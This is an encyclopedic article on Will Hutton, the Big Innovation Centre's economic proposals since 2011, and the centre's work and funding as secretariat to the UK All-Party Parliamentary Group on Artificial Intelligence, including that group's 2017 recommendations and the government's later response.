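# Will Hutton, the Big Innovation Centre and the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI

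## Who did what: Hutton, the centre and the parliamentary group

Will Hutton (born 1950) is a British political economist and newspaper columnist who co-founded the Big Innovation Centre, a London think tank that opened in 2011 with funding mostly from large companies. Since January 2017 the centre has been the secretariat of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI), an informal group of members of both Houses of the UK Parliament. The secretariat organises the group's meetings and publications, so for almost ten years the centre has helped shape how parliamentarians hear about AI. Hutton was less directly involved. The economist Birgitte Andersen has run the centre from the start, and the parliamentary group has always had its own chairs, so a proposal from either body is not necessarily Hutton's.

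### Hutton before the centre

Hutton began as a stockbroker and investment analyst, according to Granta's *Will Hutton*, a publisher's biography, and then moved to the BBC, where he was economics editor of the current affairs programme *Newsnight* from 1983 to 1988. After two years at a satellite business channel, he joined the *Guardian* as economics editor in 1990. In 1996 he became editor of the *Observer*, its Sunday sister paper, and later editor-in-chief.

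Hutton's best-known book, *The State We're In*, came out in 1995. *Will Hutton*, a profile on the website of the Progressive Economy Forum, a left-leaning economics network, ranks it among the top-selling books on political economy since 1945. The book argues for stakeholder capitalism, the view that a company has duties to its workers, suppliers and customers as well as its shareholders. Hutton thought that British business had come to prefer takeovers and quick returns to the slow work of building firms, and he wanted employees to have the right to be consulted and represented.

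In 2000 Hutton became chief executive of the Industrial Society, a charity founded in 1918 and funded largely by workplace training. At the end of 2001 the society sold its training business to Capita, an outsourcing company, for about £24 million. What remained became the Work Foundation, a research and consultancy body. In the *Spectator* article *Will Hutton, Feral Capitalist*, Matthews (2002), a lecturer at Cardiff Business School, compared this record with the book. Matthews reported that the sale had removed 80 per cent of the charity's earning capacity, that staff who refused to transfer to Capita forfeited their redundancy rights, and that another 45 jobs were about to go. Staff complained that nobody had consulted them. Matthews also put the foundation's losses at £500,000 a month, a figure nobody there would confirm or deny.

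The foundation's solicitors replied that it had expected to trade at a loss for a limited period while it built up its consultancy work, and that it had consulted the trade union. At the time of the sale, Hutton said in Personnel Today's *Capita deal gives Industrial Society learning arm ‘a dynamic future’* that he was confident of the training arm's prospects inside Capita.

Eight years after that article, the Work Foundation became insolvent. Hutton had given up the chief executive's post in 2008 but was still its executive vice chair. Accountancy Age's *Insolvent Work Foundation sold by FRP Advisory* (2010) attributed the insolvency to a deficit in a pension scheme that the charity had started in 1951. The scheme had around 600 members, only three of them still active. SCAN, a Lancaster University student newspaper, put the deficit at £26.9 million in *Thinktank purchase splits opinion*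 (2010). In October 2010 the liquidators sold the foundation to the university in a pre-packaged deal, a sale arranged in advance and completed as soon as the insolvency begins. All 43 staff kept their jobs, creditors took a loss, and Lancaster said it was not taking on the pension deficit.

It is hard to say how much of this was Hutton's responsibility. He did not create the pension scheme, which was half a century old, and one of the liquidators said such deficits were becoming critical for many organisations. But the foundation had other problems too. Subtext's *issue 83* (2011), a newsletter by Lancaster staff, reported a £2 million operating loss in the foundation's 2008 accounts and said its 2009 accounts were six months overdue when the university bought it. The business that had once earned most of the charity's income had belonged to Capita since 2001.

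Hutton remained in public life despite this. In May 2010 the new prime minister, David Cameron, had appointed him to lead a review of public sector pay. In 2011 he became principal of Hertford College, Oxford, and held the post until 2020. He also began chairing the Big Innovation Centre in 2011, so chairing it can never have been a full-time job.

### The founding of the centre

The centre began in the Work Foundation, which Lancaster University owned by then. Vince Cable, the Secretary of State for Business, Innovation and Skills, launched it in London on 8 September 2011, according to the history on the Big Innovation Centre's website. Hutton was chair and Andersen, an academic economist who specialises in innovation, was director. The centre lists ten founding sponsors under "companies": BAE Systems, Barclays, EDF Energy, the Guardian, Google, GSK, MAN Group, Nesta, PwC and Unilever.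 The Technology Strategy Board, a government agency that funded applied research, also backed the centre, as did a consortium of universities, Lord Sainsbury and the financier Jon Moulton.

Hurley (2011), in *Private sector backs hub to tackle innovation drought*, a *Telegraph* report from launch week, put the initial funding at £1.5 million, around 80 per cent of it from private backers. Andersen told Hurley that policy recommendations would form only part of the work. The centre also planned to bring universities and companies together on research projects and on "pilot companies", in which several organisations would share the risk of trying something new. Google was an active sponsor from the first week, hosting the centre's debate on 12 September about how newspapers, film-makers and other creative businesses could make money online. The managing director of Google UK introduced the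 evening.

The centre's own history says that Andersen drove "the vision" and Hutton "the public purpose". Coverage from 2011 partly supports this. Hurley's report quotes Andersen throughout on what the centre would do, and mentions Hutton only in its last line, which says he had left the vice chairmanship of the Work Foundation to chair the new body. Lancaster University's *Radical action needed across government and business to prevent decade of stagnation* (2011), a press release for the launch report that Hutton co-wrote, quotes Hutton first and at greater length. He makes the economic case, arguing that Britain "must now innovate our way out of stagnation". Hutton was the centre's public advocate, already known to ministers and editors, and Andersen ran its projects.

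Hutton's title was also narrower than it sounds. In *A step-change for UK growth and innovation* (Andersen and Hutton, 2011), a blog post for the launch, Andersen signed as director and Hutton as chair of the steering group.

On 4 August 2014 the centre separated from the Work Foundation and relaunched as an independent company, with Andersen and Hutton as co-founders. Most biographies of Hutton now use the label "co-founder", which dates from that relaunch. Both were already directors of the company from 17 July 2013, according to its Companies House entry, *BIG INNOVATION CENTRE LIMITED*.

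### How APPG AI began

MPs and peers who share an interest in a subject, such as a country, an industry or a disease, can form an all-party parliamentary group to pursue it, and hundreds of these groups exist. The House of Commons Standards Committee's *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* describes them as informal cross-party groups that are not official parliamentary bodies. They cannot make law, and they are not select committees, which are appointed by the Commons or the Lords. Select committees can call for witnesses and papers, and the government is expected to reply to them.

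The House of Commons' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015), which was in force when APPG AI began, required each group to admit any member of either House, meet at least twice a year and elect at least four officers, including at least one from the governing party and one from the main opposition. Outsiders could join but not vote. Every report had to carry a notice on its cover that neither House had approved it, because the authorities worried that readers would mistake an all-party group for a select committee.

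All-party parliamentary groups have no parliamentary staff of their own, and many rely on an outside organisation to act as secretariat. The rules required a group to name that organisation in the public register if its services were worth more than a set threshold. The group's chair, who had to be an MP, was responsible for making sure the secretariat knew and followed the rules. The secretariat had to be ready to disclose its commercial clients if it was a consultancy, or its larger corporate donors if it was a charity.

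APPG AI (2026), the AI group's brochure for 2026–27, makes its secretariat, the Big Innovation Centre, responsible for delivering the programme, organising the outputs, and advocacy and outreach. The core of the programme is the evidence meeting, a session in Parliament at which members question invited experts from companies, universities and civil society. The group then publishes a written brief and circulates it to policymakers. The centre has no vote and the officers can overrule it, but organising the sessions and their write-ups gives it some say over which experts parliamentarians hear and what is recorded, so it matters who at the centre did this work.

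The group grew out of an extraordinary general meeting in 2016 and started in January 2017, according to Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, which draws on the official register, gives 29 March 2017 as the date of first registration. The group's two chairs were Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. The rules let a peer serve as co-chair but required the registered contact to be an MP, so Metcalfe was formally responsible for the group and for the centre's conduct as its secretariat.

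An early overview, APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI* (2017), gives the group's aim as understanding how AI would affect the lives of British citizens and organisations, and how the country should therefore regulate it. The group held its first evidence meeting on 20 March 2017 and had held four by early September. They covered what AI is, the ethics of automated decisions, the ownership and use of data, and the new business models that AI made possible.

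### What Hutton did, and when he left

Andersen led the secretariat. King's College London's notice *King's staff and students part of All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* names her in that role alongside the two co-chairs and does not mention Hutton.

In 2017 the centre also put Andersen forward to speak to an official House of Lords select committee on AI. Big Innovation Centre (2017), its response of 6 September to the committee's call for evidence, offers her as the witness for any hearing and names two colleagues for other enquiries. The offer does not establish that she went on to testify. Hutton's name is not in the submission. The submission also separates the centre's views from those of the parliamentary group. It presents a Data Charter, a set of national rules on how organisations may use and share personal and business data, as the centre's own idea, and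 credits APPG AI with the call for a review of existing law. It reports that the people around the group were split on whether Britain should regulate AI at all.

Hutton was working on a different subject that autumn. The Big Innovation Centre's list of press articles includes one he wrote with Clare Chapman in the *Financial Times* on 20 November 2017 about the Purposeful Company, the centre's taskforce on what companies are for. Two weeks later Andersen wrote about AI and the ethics of data in the London business paper *City A.M.* Hutton's earlier signed work for the centre also focused on economics. Two months after the launch, for instance, he and Ken Peasnell of Lancaster's management school published a proposal for getting banks to lend more to small and medium-sized firms.

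One event connects Hutton with the parliamentary group. In April 2017 the centre held its annual spring party jointly with APPG AI, on the theme of the future office. The programme (Big Innovation Centre, 2017) lists Andersen as chief executive and Hutton as chair of the steering group, but this is weak evidence that he influenced APPG AI's thinking. There is no known record of Hutton speaking at an APPG AI meeting or advising its officers. He is also not on the current list of its advisory board, which has more than twenty members from firms such as Deloitte, BT and Meta and from several universities. He may still have spoken at an evidence meeting, since each of those has its own minutes and report.

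The end of his chairmanship has no firm date either. The best available indication is a Companies House record that Hutton resigned as a director of the centre's company on 14 November 2022. The two roles may have ended at different times, since a person can chair a steering group without sitting on the company's board. The Ditchley Foundation's *Mr Will Hutton*, a biography written in 2022 or later, lists the centre under "Formerly". Some speaker agencies still bill him as its chair, but the dated filing is much better evidence because agencies have little reason to keep such pages current.

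Hutton stayed longer on the board of a second company, leaving on 27 February 2024. Companies House's *BIG INNOVATION HUB LIMITED* lists no directors other than him and Andersen. The register does not show how the company relates to the centre.

In July 2026, Big Innovation Centre's *Leadership and Advisors* listed Andersen as chief executive and co-founder and did not list Hutton in any capacity. Andersen's fellow director at the company is now Xiangdong Xiong, who joined the board six months before Hutton left it. The centre is still secretariat to APPG AI.

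## The centre's plan for an innovation-led British economy

Andersen, Brinkley and Hutton (2011) set out the centre's opening economic programme in *Making the UK a Global Innovation Hub*. They wanted Britain to be one of the world's leading places for innovation and investment by 2025. They thought this would happen only if the government began to invest like an entrepreneur, putting money into the conditions that new businesses need. Hutton shares responsibility for the proposals with his co-authors, Andersen and the economist Ian Brinkley. The sponsors did not sign the report, and according to a notice at the back, the views are the authors' own.

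### The argument of the 2011 report

The centre argued that the British economy had run out of easy ways to grow. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research put the permanent damage from the recession at 4 per cent of GDP. Public and private debt together was close to 500 per cent of GDP, of which the public sector owed only about 70 percentage points. Consumers could no longer borrow as they had before the crisis, and ministers were cutting spending. The centre did not think that interest rates and budgets could solve this on their own, so growth had to come from innovation.

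The centre put its hopes in general purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which change most of an economy. It included new ways of organising work, such as the factory system. It predicted that as many of these technologies would arrive in the 21st century as in the previous 500 years. It divided industrial history since 1785 into waves, from water power, which lasted 60 years, to the digital economy, which it gave 30. A sixth wave, from 2020 to 2040, would rest on life sciences, health and low-carbon energy. The centre expected this wave to replace older sources of growth, but did not promise that the economy would grow faster than before. It predicted that countries that were slow to adopt the new technologies would lose out.

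Economists already had a standard explanation of why companies spend too little on research. A laboratory costs a great deal before it produces anything, the results are uncertain, and competitors may copy them. Governments usually respond with grants, tax breaks and patents. Andersen and her co-authors accepted this but thought it covered only part of the problem. A company can have a good invention and a sound patent and still fail because its bank does not understand the business, local colleges do not train the technicians it needs, or public buyers stick to suppliers they know. No single firm can fix all of that, and they thought private companies could not carry the "unknowable risks" of rebuilding a whole economy alone. They also did not expect the slump to force companies to innovate, because in their reading of history booms, rather than slumps, set off waves of innovation.

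They called firms, lenders, universities, workers and public bodies together an innovation ecosystem, and drew up a grid for finding its weak points. The columns are customers, companies, knowledge institutions such as universities, third parties such as banks and unions, and government. The rows are "system failures". A region may lack fast broadband, and patent law or a general fear of risk may hinder innovation. Organisations that need each other may never meet. Small firms may lack the skills to change, and whole industries can get stuck with an old technology. They also listed government failure, meaning both harmful intervention and failure to act.

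The grid was more a checklist than a finding. The authors had not yet worked out which failures were worst in Britain, and left that to the centre's future research. They admitted that there was little systematic evidence for the common complaint that banks neglect fast-growing small firms, but still recommended a much larger investment fund.

The centre wanted the state to lead. Hutton's reason, reported at the launch in HR Magazine's *UK faces a 'lost decade' of stagnation in growth and jobs*, was that "confidence among businesses is so fragile at present". The centre called such a government the enterprising state. This state would find the failures, check whether existing policies dealt with them, and then write a long-term plan, dropping whatever did not work. It would use direct funding, regulation and the public sector's power as a customer. The centre estimated that general cuts in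 company tax in the 2011 Budget cost about four times as much as support for enterprise and innovation. It wanted to reverse that ratio in the next spending period, because other countries could easily copy a tax cut.

### The main proposals

| Subject | Position in September 2011 | What the authors wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Strategy Board | Government agency funding applied research | The world's most effective funder of research into general purpose technologies |
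| Technology and innovation centres | £200 million announced in the 2010 Budget | An earlier second wave, with matching funding |
| Business Growth Fund | An existing investor in growing firms | Capital of at least £10 billion |
| Green Investment Bank | Planned but not yet open | An earlier launch and significantly more capital |
| Regional Growth Fund | No specific innovation objective | A funding stream for innovation, matching the £400 million that regional agencies used to spend |
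| Takeovers | No explicit question about the effect on innovation | A study of whether to require one |

Every body in the table already existed or was planned. The centre added a demand that they be given more money and a common purpose. It took the investment company 3i as its model for the Business Growth Fund but did not say who would supply the £10 billion, and it conceded that there would be little new public money for some years.

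### How the plan would treat a growing firm

A small company that has patented a medical sensor might need a £5 million loan to make it in quantity. Its bank would want security, but a company that rents its building may own little except its patents. *Why Britain needs an innovation bank* (Andersen, 2014) explained that banks do not lend against things they cannot value, and patents have no reliable market price. A buy-to-let landlord, with property to offer as security, can borrow much more easily. Andersen reported that 57 per cent of innovative firms had trouble getting finance in 2012, up from 38 per cent in 2007, but the financial crisis made credit scarcer for everyone between those dates. The UK government's *The role of intellectual property and intangible assets*, a study of lending against patents and similar assets, offers better evidence for Andersen's explanation. It cites a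 finding that about 55 per cent of term loans to small and medium-sized firms required collateral.

Under the 2011 plan, the company could apply to the Technology Strategy Board for a grant and test its sensor at a technology and innovation centre. A public hospital might become an early customer. The company could raise the remaining money by selling shares to the enlarged Business Growth Fund. Andersen's 2014 article added a proposal for an innovation bank that would insure the value of patents. If experts valued this company's patents at £4 million and the innovation bank insured half, a lender could count on £2 million even if the company failed. The patents would be no easier to value, but the innovation bank would bear the cost of a mistake instead of the lender.

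Suppose an American company offers £100 million for the firm. The 2011 report proposed only that the government "examine the feasibility" of making regulators consider innovation when they judge whether a takeover is in the public interest. It did not specify which deals this would cover or what should happen if a deal looked harmful, so the sale would probably go through. Some specialists think many such sales should go ahead. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *How the UK could boost growth through better innovation policies*, David Connell and Bobby Reddy describe foreign purchases of promising British firms as a normal part of a global economy from which Britain benefits. They would rather make it easier for founders to list their companies on the London stock market and keep control.

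Hutton later went further, telling MPs in October 2025 that when an American company buys a major British technology firm, the public grants behind it should be repaid, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Financing the real economy* (2025). Repayment would return some money to the taxpayer but would hardly deter a determined buyer. If the Leeds company had received £1 million in grants, repaying them would add 1 per cent to the cost of the deal.

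### Intangible assets and company purpose

Andersen's work on patents became part of a larger project on intangible assets, which are valuable things without physical form, such as software, data, designs and skills. She chaired the group that produced Big Innovation Centre's *Intangible Asset Reporting and an Intangible Assets Charter* (2017). The group included members from the Bank of England and the Office for National Statistics, but not Hutton. It wanted companies to report their intangible assets every year to Companies House and the statistics office. It also proposed new markets for intellectual property and a public scheme to underwrite part of its value, so that more firms could borrow against it. The same document contains the Data Charter.

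One of the centre's proposals was to build a global exchange for intellectual property on a prototype called IPExchange.global, in which it disclosed that it was the majority shareholder. The Productivity Institute (2023) found signs that investment in intangible assets now raises productivity less than it did before the financial crisis, which casts some doubt on how much growth the programme could have produced.

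Hutton put more of his own work into the Purposeful Company taskforce, which the centre convened in 2015. A purposeful company is one with a declared aim beyond profit. The taskforce's first business forums used extracts from his book *How Good We Can Be* as their starting point (Big Innovation Centre, 2015). Hutton co-chaired the steering group with Clare Chapman, a company director, and wrote Big Innovation Centre's *The Purposeful Company* (2017) with four others. Andersen was an adviser.

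One line of the 2011 report called for shareholders to act as trustees of long-term growth. The 2017 report turned this into 22 recommendations. It argued that ownership of British companies was too scattered. An investor with a tiny stake has little reason to supervise managers, because the other shareholders would get most of the benefit. The report therefore recommended removing obstacles to blockholders, investors with stakes large enough to make supervision worthwhile. Companies would also have to write their purpose into their articles of association, the document that sets out a company's internal rules. The taskforce's members, who included people from Barclays and the Bank of England, endorsed the report's general aims but not every recommendation.

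The authors still wanted more money for growing firms. They proposed that pension schemes put part of their members' savings into purposeful companies by default, which could create a pool of up to £100 billion by 2030. They also wanted ways to finance an expansion of the British Business Bank, a public investor in smaller firms, and the Business Growth Fund, which Hutton still thought was too small six years after the launch report.

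### Where Britain stood in 2025

The technology and innovation centres, which became the Catapult Centres, have the clearest later record. The government set them up in response to a 2010 review by the technology investor Hermann Hauser, so the idea was not the Big Innovation Centre's. Andersen contributed afterwards, with a 2013 study of how to measure the centres' performance. Birkbeck's *Developing a co-creation model for innovation in the UK and EU* says that the public innovation agency Innovate UK adopted her recommendations, and that this played a key part in the government's decision to add £1 billion to the scheme. Birkbeck employed Andersen part-time and wrote the document to show assessors the impact of its research, so it had reason to rate her influence highly. By 2020 the Catapults reported having supported 8,332 small and medium-sized firms, but this figure does not show how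 many of those firms would have managed without them.

Hutton's proposals came to rely on the British Business Bank to invest in growing firms. Andersen had complained in 2014 that the government was creating the bank without any capacity to lend. By October 2025, when Hutton gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, it could invest up to £50 million in a single company. Hutton had left the centre's board three years earlier and appeared as co-chair of the Purposeful Company, where he and his colleagues had written *The Growth Trilogy*, three papers he drew on in his evidence. He cited Pragmatic Semiconductor, a chipmaker that had also attracted several private investors, as an example of the bank's value. Hutton said that when the bank leads an investment, venture capitalists take it as a signal to follow because the bank has already examined the company.

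Hutton nevertheless told MPs that growing firms were short of £10 billion to £15 billion of investment a year. He wanted pension funds to merge until each held at least £25 billion, and preferably £50 billion, because small funds cannot afford many risky investments. Under his plan, defined-contribution schemes, where the pension depends on how the savings perform, would normally hold a quarter of their share portfolio in British companies, and would lose tax concessions if that share fell below 12.5 per cent. Others close to government also want to mobilise these savings. In *CST advice on scale-up finance for innovative science and technology companies*, McLean and Browne, co-chairs of the government's science advisory council, urged ministers to encourage public and private investment "at scale".

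The 2011 paper did not set out how to measure whether Britain had become a global hub. Hutton said in his evidence that the country ranked third, after the United States and China, for the number of unicorns (companies that investors have valued at $1 billion or more) it had produced in 20 years. Hutton (2026), in *Escaping The State We're In*, adds that venture capital investment reached $24 billion in 2025, close to the total for the rest of Europe. But technology companies made up only 1 per cent of the value of the British stock market, compared with 30 per cent in the United States.

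Britain does less well on wider economic measures. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Start ups and Scale ups in UK Technology Sectors* (2025) notes that the government acknowledged in its 2025 industrial strategy that British business investment was low for an advanced economy. The Productivity Institute had already described the country as an outlier for how severely its productivity growth had slowed since the financial crisis. The centre's plan was meant to lift the whole economy, and although Britain had become a very good place to start a technology company, that had not yet happened.

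Hutton blames much of the gap on companies being sold too early. He told the committee that 94 per cent of British start-ups and scale-ups sell to another company before they reach maturity, about half of them to foreign buyers. His estimate of the resulting loss is unreliable. In the 2026 paper he says that each foreign sale loses an average of $5 billion over a decade, that there were about 1,200 such sales between 2011 and 2021, and that the total loss is nearly $1 trillion by 2026. Multiplying the first two figures gives $6 trillion. Some of the sales were less than ten years old in 2026, but that explains only part of the difference.

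### Can governments invest well?

The best-known case for state investment in innovation is the economist Mariana Mazzucato's *The Entrepreneurial State*, which first appeared in 2011 as a short work for the think tank Demos. She argued that governments paid for many of the breakthroughs credited to private entrepreneurs. Free-market critics have mostly focused on her, but some of their objections also apply to Hutton and Andersen.

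Alberto Mingardi, who directs a free-market think tank in Milan, made one of them in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2015). He argued that many of the innovations Mazzucato lists were unintended side effects of public spending, so they are no evidence that officials can choose well. Nintil's *Mingardi contra Mazzucato* quotes the central point, that a defender of governments that pick winners must first show that they "did actually pick winners". *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (McCloskey and Mingardi, 2020) extended the criticism to economic history. It attributes modern wealth to a change in political and social ideas in north-western Europe between 1517 and 1789, which freed people to use their ingenuity, rather than to state direction.

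Another objection is that officials have less detailed information than entrepreneurs and less freedom to act on it. The IMF's *Taking on the critics* (2020), a section of a profile of Mazzucato, quotes Arthur Diamond's argument that entrepreneurs know their field closely and can follow a hunch or learn by trial and error.

The argument about credit does limited damage to the 2011 report, which relied much more on gaps between institutions than on the state's record as an inventor. The argument about knowledge is harder to answer, and the report itself supplies an example. It included artificial intelligence in its table of technologies for 2020 to 2040, but its text focused on life sciences and low-carbon energy and dismissed forecasts of even "semi-intelligent machines" as wildly optimistic. Less than six years later the centre was running a parliamentary group on AI. An official who had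 shared the report's view in 2011 would probably have put little money into AI.

The authors replied that nobody could predict the next general purpose technologies, so government should build foundations that would be useful whichever ones arrived. This is a good defence of broadband and technical training, but it does not apply to a £10 billion investment fund, whose managers have to choose companies.

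In October 2025 Charlie Maynard, an MP and former entrepreneur, told Hutton that governments generally make "terrible investment decisions", and that Norway and Singapore get better results by leaving their state funds alone. Hutton replied that the British Business Bank supplied between 10 and 20 per cent of the country's venture capital and had created more than 50 unicorns. He accepted that many of its investments would fail, as they do for private venture capitalists. He completely agreed that the bank must be free to make its own commercial decisions, and thought that politicians probably put too much pressure on it.

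The unicorns are not conclusive evidence of the bank's success, because private investors backed many of the same companies and might have done so without it. A fair test would compare the bank's returns with those of private funds, and its companies with similar ones it turned down. Hutton made neither comparison. He also agreed with Maynard less fully than he seemed to. He wants the bank to be independent, but he also wants the government to ensure that fast-growing companies keep mostly British shareholders and stay in the country. If the bank had that task, it would sometimes have to turn down the most profitable deal.

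## What the parliamentary group proposed on AI, who paid and what followed

APPG AI made its main proposals in December 2017, when it called for a Minister for AI, a national charter on the use of data and audits of companies' algorithms. The Big Innovation Centre had put several of the same ideas to the House of Lords three months earlier. Ministers later did some of what the group wanted, usually in a weaker form, but there is little evidence that they were following its advice. Deloitte, BT and other organisations with an interest in AI policy have paid the centre to run the group, and critics of such arrangements worry about whose evidence parliamentarians hear.

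### How the group works

In 2017 the group held 15 events: seven evidence meetings, four advisory board meetings, two dinners and two receptions. APPG AI (2017), its findings for that year, gives a total of 1,309 participants, but this adds up the acceptances for every event, so someone who signed up for five events counts five times. The group also reported contact with 45 MPs, seven peers and five parliamentary researchers. Even if it counted them differently from the participants, most of the audience must have come from outside Parliament.

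The evidence meetings have kept much the same format since. APPG AI's *AI & Government* (2025) transcribes and summarises a meeting on public services held on 20 January 2025. The speakers included a fellow of the Oxford Internet Institute, a colonel from the Ministry of Defence and a director of Cognizant, an IT company that was then helping to fund the secretariat. The brief lists the group as its author and the centre as its publisher.

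The advisory board meets four times a year. The Big Innovation Centre gives board members the job of commenting on the group's work and helping its officers shape strategy.

### The centre's evidence to the Lords

The Big Innovation Centre's submission of 6 September 2017 to the Lords committee on AI dealt only with narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task well but cannot reason about the world as a person would. The Centre expected most near-term advances to be of this kind. Its focus on narrow AI was fair at the time, but it left out general-purpose systems, which now raise some of the hardest questions for legislators.

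The main proposal was the Data Charter. The centre thought existing policy concentrated on protecting data and gave its holders too little reason to share it. In 2013 it had run a one-day hackathon with Camden Council, where computer scientists and large companies looked for ways to improve housing repairs, policing and the ambulance service. They could not get detailed enough data, particularly on social housing. The centre contrasted this with New York, where the mayor's analysts had combined records of boilers, sprinklers, local taxes and past fires. It wrote that the Grenfell Tower fire of June 2017 had made the problem much more urgent.

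The charter's rules would let people know how organisations were using their data. They would also allow "fair use", a copyright term for limited reuse of a work without permission. Anyone could reuse data as long as they did not compete with its owner or damage the owner's ability to make money from it. For example, a start-up might use an energy supplier's records to find badly insulated flats, but could not use them to win the supplier's customers. These conditions would protect the supplier's business, but not a tenant who does not want a stranger to know when the flat is empty.

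The centre also wanted people to share their data by default, from birth, unless they opted out. It compared data to a telephone, which is useless if nobody else has one. The comparison has some merit, because a database with many gaps can mislead the people who use it. The centre also promised that the charter would increase public trust, but a default makes trust harder to measure, because people who never opt out may approve of the arrangement or may not know about it.

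To show what was at stake, the centre cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that applications built on personal data could be worth €1 trillion a year in Europe by 2020. The estimate covered the whole market's potential, not the amount a British charter would add.

The centre made three other main requests. It wanted Britain to lead work on an international code of ethics, which would build on the charter and guide the ethics boards that companies were setting up. It wanted government to become the lead user of AI, both in public services and in planning the Budget and the industrial strategy. The third request concerned official statistics, which it argued were out of date. For example, an energy company that helps customers to use less looks less productive because statisticians count the energy it sells. The centre stood to gain if ministers agreed, because it had piloted its own AI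 tools for assessing regional economies and invited readers to get in touch about them.

Finally, APPG AI asked for a quick review of existing law on data before any new regulation. The European Parliament had published a similar but broader review in 2016, identifying 39 EU laws and other documents that might need revision.

### The group's findings

The group published its own findings in December. They overlap heavily with the centre's evidence.

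| Subject | The centre, September 2017 | The group, December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A Data Charter with "fair use" and sharing unless people opt out | A National Data Charter, with no mention of fair use or opting out |
| Public sector | Lead user of AI, including for the Budget and industrial strategy | Lead user of AI in health, energy, transport, education and social housing |
| Existing law | A review before any new regulation | Research into data protection law and its effects |
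| Ethics | An international code and a consumer watchdog | Incentives for company ethics boards, and an international forum |
| Algorithms | No specific proposal | Standard records of decisions, and audits |
| Ministers | No specific proposal | A Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office |

The group also asked for investment in companies rich in intangible assets, the subject of Andersen's other project that year. Some overlap with the centre's evidence was natural, since the centre had based part of it on the group's first four meetings. But the centre had the idea for the Data Charter first, and the group's findings left out the charter's two most contentious clauses. Either the officers objected to them or the centre chose not to press them.

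The group's "key recommendation" was a Minister for AI, who would coordinate several new bodies, including an Office for AI, an AI Council of industry figures and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government had already announced these bodies. The minister would also promote AI across government, keep public confidence high and make Britain more competitive. These aims could conflict, for instance if a department wanted to use a system that the public distrusted.

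The group organised the rest of its programme under six headings:

- **Data:** besides the charter, public bodies should have access to private data, just as companies have access to public data.
- **Infrastructure:** every region should have reliable digital networks, including 5G and full fibre, with a target date such as 2025 for a basic version.
- **Skills:** schools should teach AI from an early age, and training should cover creativity and problem-solving as well as mathematics.
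- **Innovation and entrepreneurship:** smaller firms should receive incentives to adopt AI.
- **Trade:** a specialist body should promote British AI exports.
- **Accountability:** organisations should answer for the decisions their algorithms make.

The last heading contained the most demanding proposals. If a bank used an algorithm to refuse a mortgage, it would be responsible for the refusal and would have to keep a clear, standardised record of how the system had reached it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would set up audits to check that companies met high standards, but the group did not say what penalty a company would face for failing one. The group also wanted companies to have internal ethics boards, which it proposed to encourage with incentives rather than require by law.

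### What the government did

Viscount Camrose became Britain's first minister with AI in the job title in March 2023, more than five years after the group recommended such a post. He was a junior minister in the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whereas the group had wanted the post to be in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across departments. Parallel Parliament lists Camrose as a vice-chair of APPG AI for a single day, 22 February 2023. This connects him to the group but does not show that the group helped create the post, and no known government document credits it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a more likely explanation for the government's timing.

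The Data Charter had less success. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in Britain in May 2018, an organisation that relies on consent cannot treat silence as agreement. In 2021 ministers postponed a plan to collect GP records in England on an opt-out basis after doctors and privacy campaigners objected. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 comes closer to what the centre wanted. It lets ministers create schemes that require a company to pass a customer's data to another business, but only if the customer asks.

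The government adopted part of the group's idea on audits. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became an adviser with no power to inspect companies. In December 2021 it published a plan to develop a market in AI assurance, in which businesses pay outside specialists to check their systems. That year the government also introduced a standard for recording the use of algorithms, but only for public bodies, so the bank in the example above would still not have to keep the standardised record the group proposed.

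The Lords committee was a more direct route to influence. Lord Clement-Jones chaired it while he was co-chair of APPG AI, and two other officers of the group, the Bishop of Oxford and Lord Holmes, were also members. The committee's report of April 2018 proposed a cross-sector code of AI ethics and opposed blanket regulation of AI, both of which were close to the Big Innovation Centre's position. But the committee had received more than 200 written submissions, and many others also wanted a code or urged caution about new law. In its reply that June, the government expected the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to do much of the work on ethics. Given the shared membership, the group's discussions probably informed the committee, but nobody can say which conclusions would have been different without them.

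### Who pays for the secretariat

The group receives no direct funding, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the official register. Organisations pay the centre, and the group registers the centre's work as a benefit in kind. The first entry, for the year from 23 January 2017, lists Barclays, Deloitte, PwC, KPMG, Olswang, BP and Oxford University as funders. Entries that began in July 2017, 2018 and 2019 list none. By January 2020 the register listed 13 funders, including Microsoft and Oracle, and a year later it listed seven. Deloitte and the law firm Olswang, which became part of CMS in 2017, appear in every entry that lists funders.

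The register has not always matched the group's own publications. APPG AI (2023), the programme for 2023–24, acknowledges 13 supporters. Seven of them, including BT, Cognizant and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, are missing from the register's lists of payers for both January 2023 and January 2024. Some may have joined during the year or helped without paying for the secretariat.

The fullest entry covers 21 October 2024 to 20 October 2025. It values the centre's services at between £90,001 and £91,500 and lists 19 payers, according to *APPG Register Changes* (2026) by mySociety, a charity that tracks the register. Most were companies, including BT, Capgemini, Deloitte, EY and Santander. The others included two universities, the public agency Innovate UK, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI. An equal split would have been less than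 £5,000 each, but the register does not show what any of them paid.

The latest known entry, registered on 30 March 2026, is less informative because it gives the centre as the source and names no payers. The centre may have covered the cost itself, or the names may be missing. mySociety gives the entry's value as £49,501 to £51,000 for the period from 26 January to 20 October 2026, about a quarter less per month than before. Groups can update their entries later. In May 2026 the parliamentary group on data centres changed one to show that Google and ARK Data Centres were paying its secretariat. The AI group had made no similar change by the end of June.

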